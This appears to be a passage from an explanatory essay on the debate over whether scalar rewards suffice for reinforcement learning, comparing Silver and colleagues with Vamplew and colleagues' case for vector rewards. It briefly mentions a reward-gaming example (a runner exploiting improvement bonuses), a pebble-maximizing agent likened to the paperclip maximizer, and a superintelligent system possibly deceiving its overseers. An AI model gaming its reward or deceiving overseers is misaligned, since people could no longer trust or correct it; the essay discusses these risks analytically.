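| Average utility over runs | One where an outcome should have a probability of at least a half, and more makes no difference |
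| Utility of average outcomes | A strict priority between two objectives that the agent can trade off continuously |

An objective written in linear temporal logic ranks policies by how likely they are to satisfy a condition such as "eventually reach the exit" or "never fall into the pit". A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step will almost certainly fall eventually in an endless run. It therefore ranks as low as a robot that falls immediately, although under a discounted reward it does almost as well as one that never falls.

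Subramani and colleagues find that, with enough objectives, the utility of the average can produce every ranking that average utility can, and more, but only for stationary policies. In the earlier example with two seasons, reading the stock report correctly and misreading it gave the same average outcomes but different average utilities, so no utility of the average can rank one above the other. Once policies can depend on history, neither criterion can produce all the rankings that the other can. The restriction to stationary policies is important because a scalar reward often works only with a memory of past rewards.

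The comparison also leaves out how hard each goal is to optimize. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no efficient general method exists for the most expressive approaches. If a scalar reward can express a designer's goal, the designer gains nothing from a more expressive approach and may have to give up reliable algorithms.

Abel and Ho suggest separating form from meaning in reinforcement learning, as linguists do with sentences. They treat rewards as the form and preferences between policies as the meaning. Rewards of 3 and 2 euros per kilo look different from rewards of 30 and 20, but they mean the same thing because they rank all policies identically.

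Rewriting a goal as a reward can change the goal by accident. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets a smaller goal of improving on the previous day's time. If each minute gained earns a bonus and each minute lost carries no penalty, the runner earns the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again indefinitely. An equal penalty for each lost minute fixes this, because the bonuses and penalties then cancel, as in the conversion for average utility, and the total depends only on the first and last times.

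In their survey, Abel and Ho write that constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic goals can express more than rewards that depend only on the latest step. They also observe that researchers have valued such rewards largely for making computation easy. On this view, Silver and colleagues' preference for scalar rewards could be a good engineering choice even if the reward hypothesis is false.

### The case for vector rewards

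*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that rewards can drive intelligent behaviour but argues that they should be vectors. One argument is that some Pareto-optimal policies aren't best under any weighted sum of the objectives, as in Deep Sea Treasure. This is mainly a problem for users who insist on deterministic policies. Silver and colleagues also don't limit themselves to weighted sums, since they mention risk-averse utilities.

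In their forum post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley agree that a non-linear scalar reward can work for average utility if the state includes the running totals, but object that the agent then gets no reward until the end of the run. Rewarding the agent for each change in utility as it happens largely answers this objection. Suppose a run's utility is the number of parcels delivered if total harm is at most 2, and zero otherwise. A robot that has delivered five parcels without harm has received a total reward of 5. If it then causes 3 units of harm, it immediately receives a reward of −5 and can connect the loss to what it just did.

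Their stronger objection is that a scalar reward can't optimize the utility of the average return over many runs. A defender's best answer is to treat a long series of runs as one run, which works only if the agent can keep a total of its returns across them.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a scalar can't represent strict priorities. The same objection applies to the forum post's alternative of combining a vector of rewards with a utility function, because that function also returns a single number. To follow strict priorities, the agent would have to compare the vectors directly.

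Both sides claim to have the more general theory. Vamplew and colleagues answer Silver and colleagues by noting that a scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so vector methods also solve scalar problems, but not the reverse. This is true of the two classes of problems, but when the user's utility function is known and applies to each run, the designer can convert the vector problem into a scalar one and use scalar methods. Those methods don't cover utilities that apply to averages over runs or utilities that nobody knows yet. The forum post concedes that the generality has drawbacks, since multi-objective methods usually need more computation and researchers have studied them much less.

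Their argument from flexibility is more convincing. An agent with a vector reward can learn about all its objectives at once and adapt quickly when the user's priorities change. According to the forum post, an agent with a scalar reward has to learn a new policy and needs many observations of the new reward, even if it keeps its model of the environment. A defender of scalar rewards can reply that the weights could be an input to the agent, or that the designer could use the new reward formula to rescore old experience. Both replies work only if someone recorded the objectives separately, which Vamplew and colleagues recommend, and even a vector reward doesn't let the designer rescore experience for an objective that nobody measured.

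Vamplew and colleagues also find support in biology. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but animals pursue food, water, company and relief from pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, and Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward could combine them. But a scalar reward could do so if the state included how hungry or injured the animal is. They mention evidence that parts of the brain may compare different goods on a common scale, with weights that change with the animal's needs, and such a reward could do the same. The biological evidence does suggest that separate signals are useful for learning. Silver and colleagues could accept this, and Vamplew and colleagues grant that an agent with one external reward might develop such signals internally, though they think it more practical for designers to build them in.

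The dispute about safety starts from an example in *Reward is enough*, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. Silver and colleagues imagine that the agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues liken this agent to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The danger is real, but it comes from rewarding only pebbles. A scalar reward could include a penalty for harming people, and a vector reward that covered only pebbles and speed would be just as dangerous.

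Separate objectives may still make omissions and bad trade-offs easier to correct. The forum post reports that, in its authors' own work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took much more tuning with a single objective than with several. This is direct evidence for the practical claim, but it comes from a few problems and from advocates of the method.

Readers of the post criticized both sides. One asked what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The authors' side replied that it makes mistakes in specifying the reward less likely, helps the agent find the best trade-off and lets it adapt when values change. Another reader remarked that replacing "reward" with "physics" throughout *Reward is enough* would support a "physics-is-enough" hypothesis equally well. This is a fair objection to the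 claim that any behaviour can be described by some reward, which Silver and colleagues treat as the weaker claim. It doesn't refute their prediction, which experiments can test, that maximizing even simple rewards will produce a wide range of abilities.

Vamplew and colleagues also want people to review an agent's trade-offs after deployment. They imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognizes the parrot as an animal but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage and production. If it keeps these objectives separate and tracks its uncertainty, it can notice that the trade-off is new and ask a person or shut down. If the parrot flies into the production line, the system has to act at once, and people can later check whether they agree with what it did. An agent with a scalar reward could also be uncertain, but it would be harder for its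 overseers to see which objectives were in conflict. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways people can't follow, and they don't claim that separate objectives would guarantee control.
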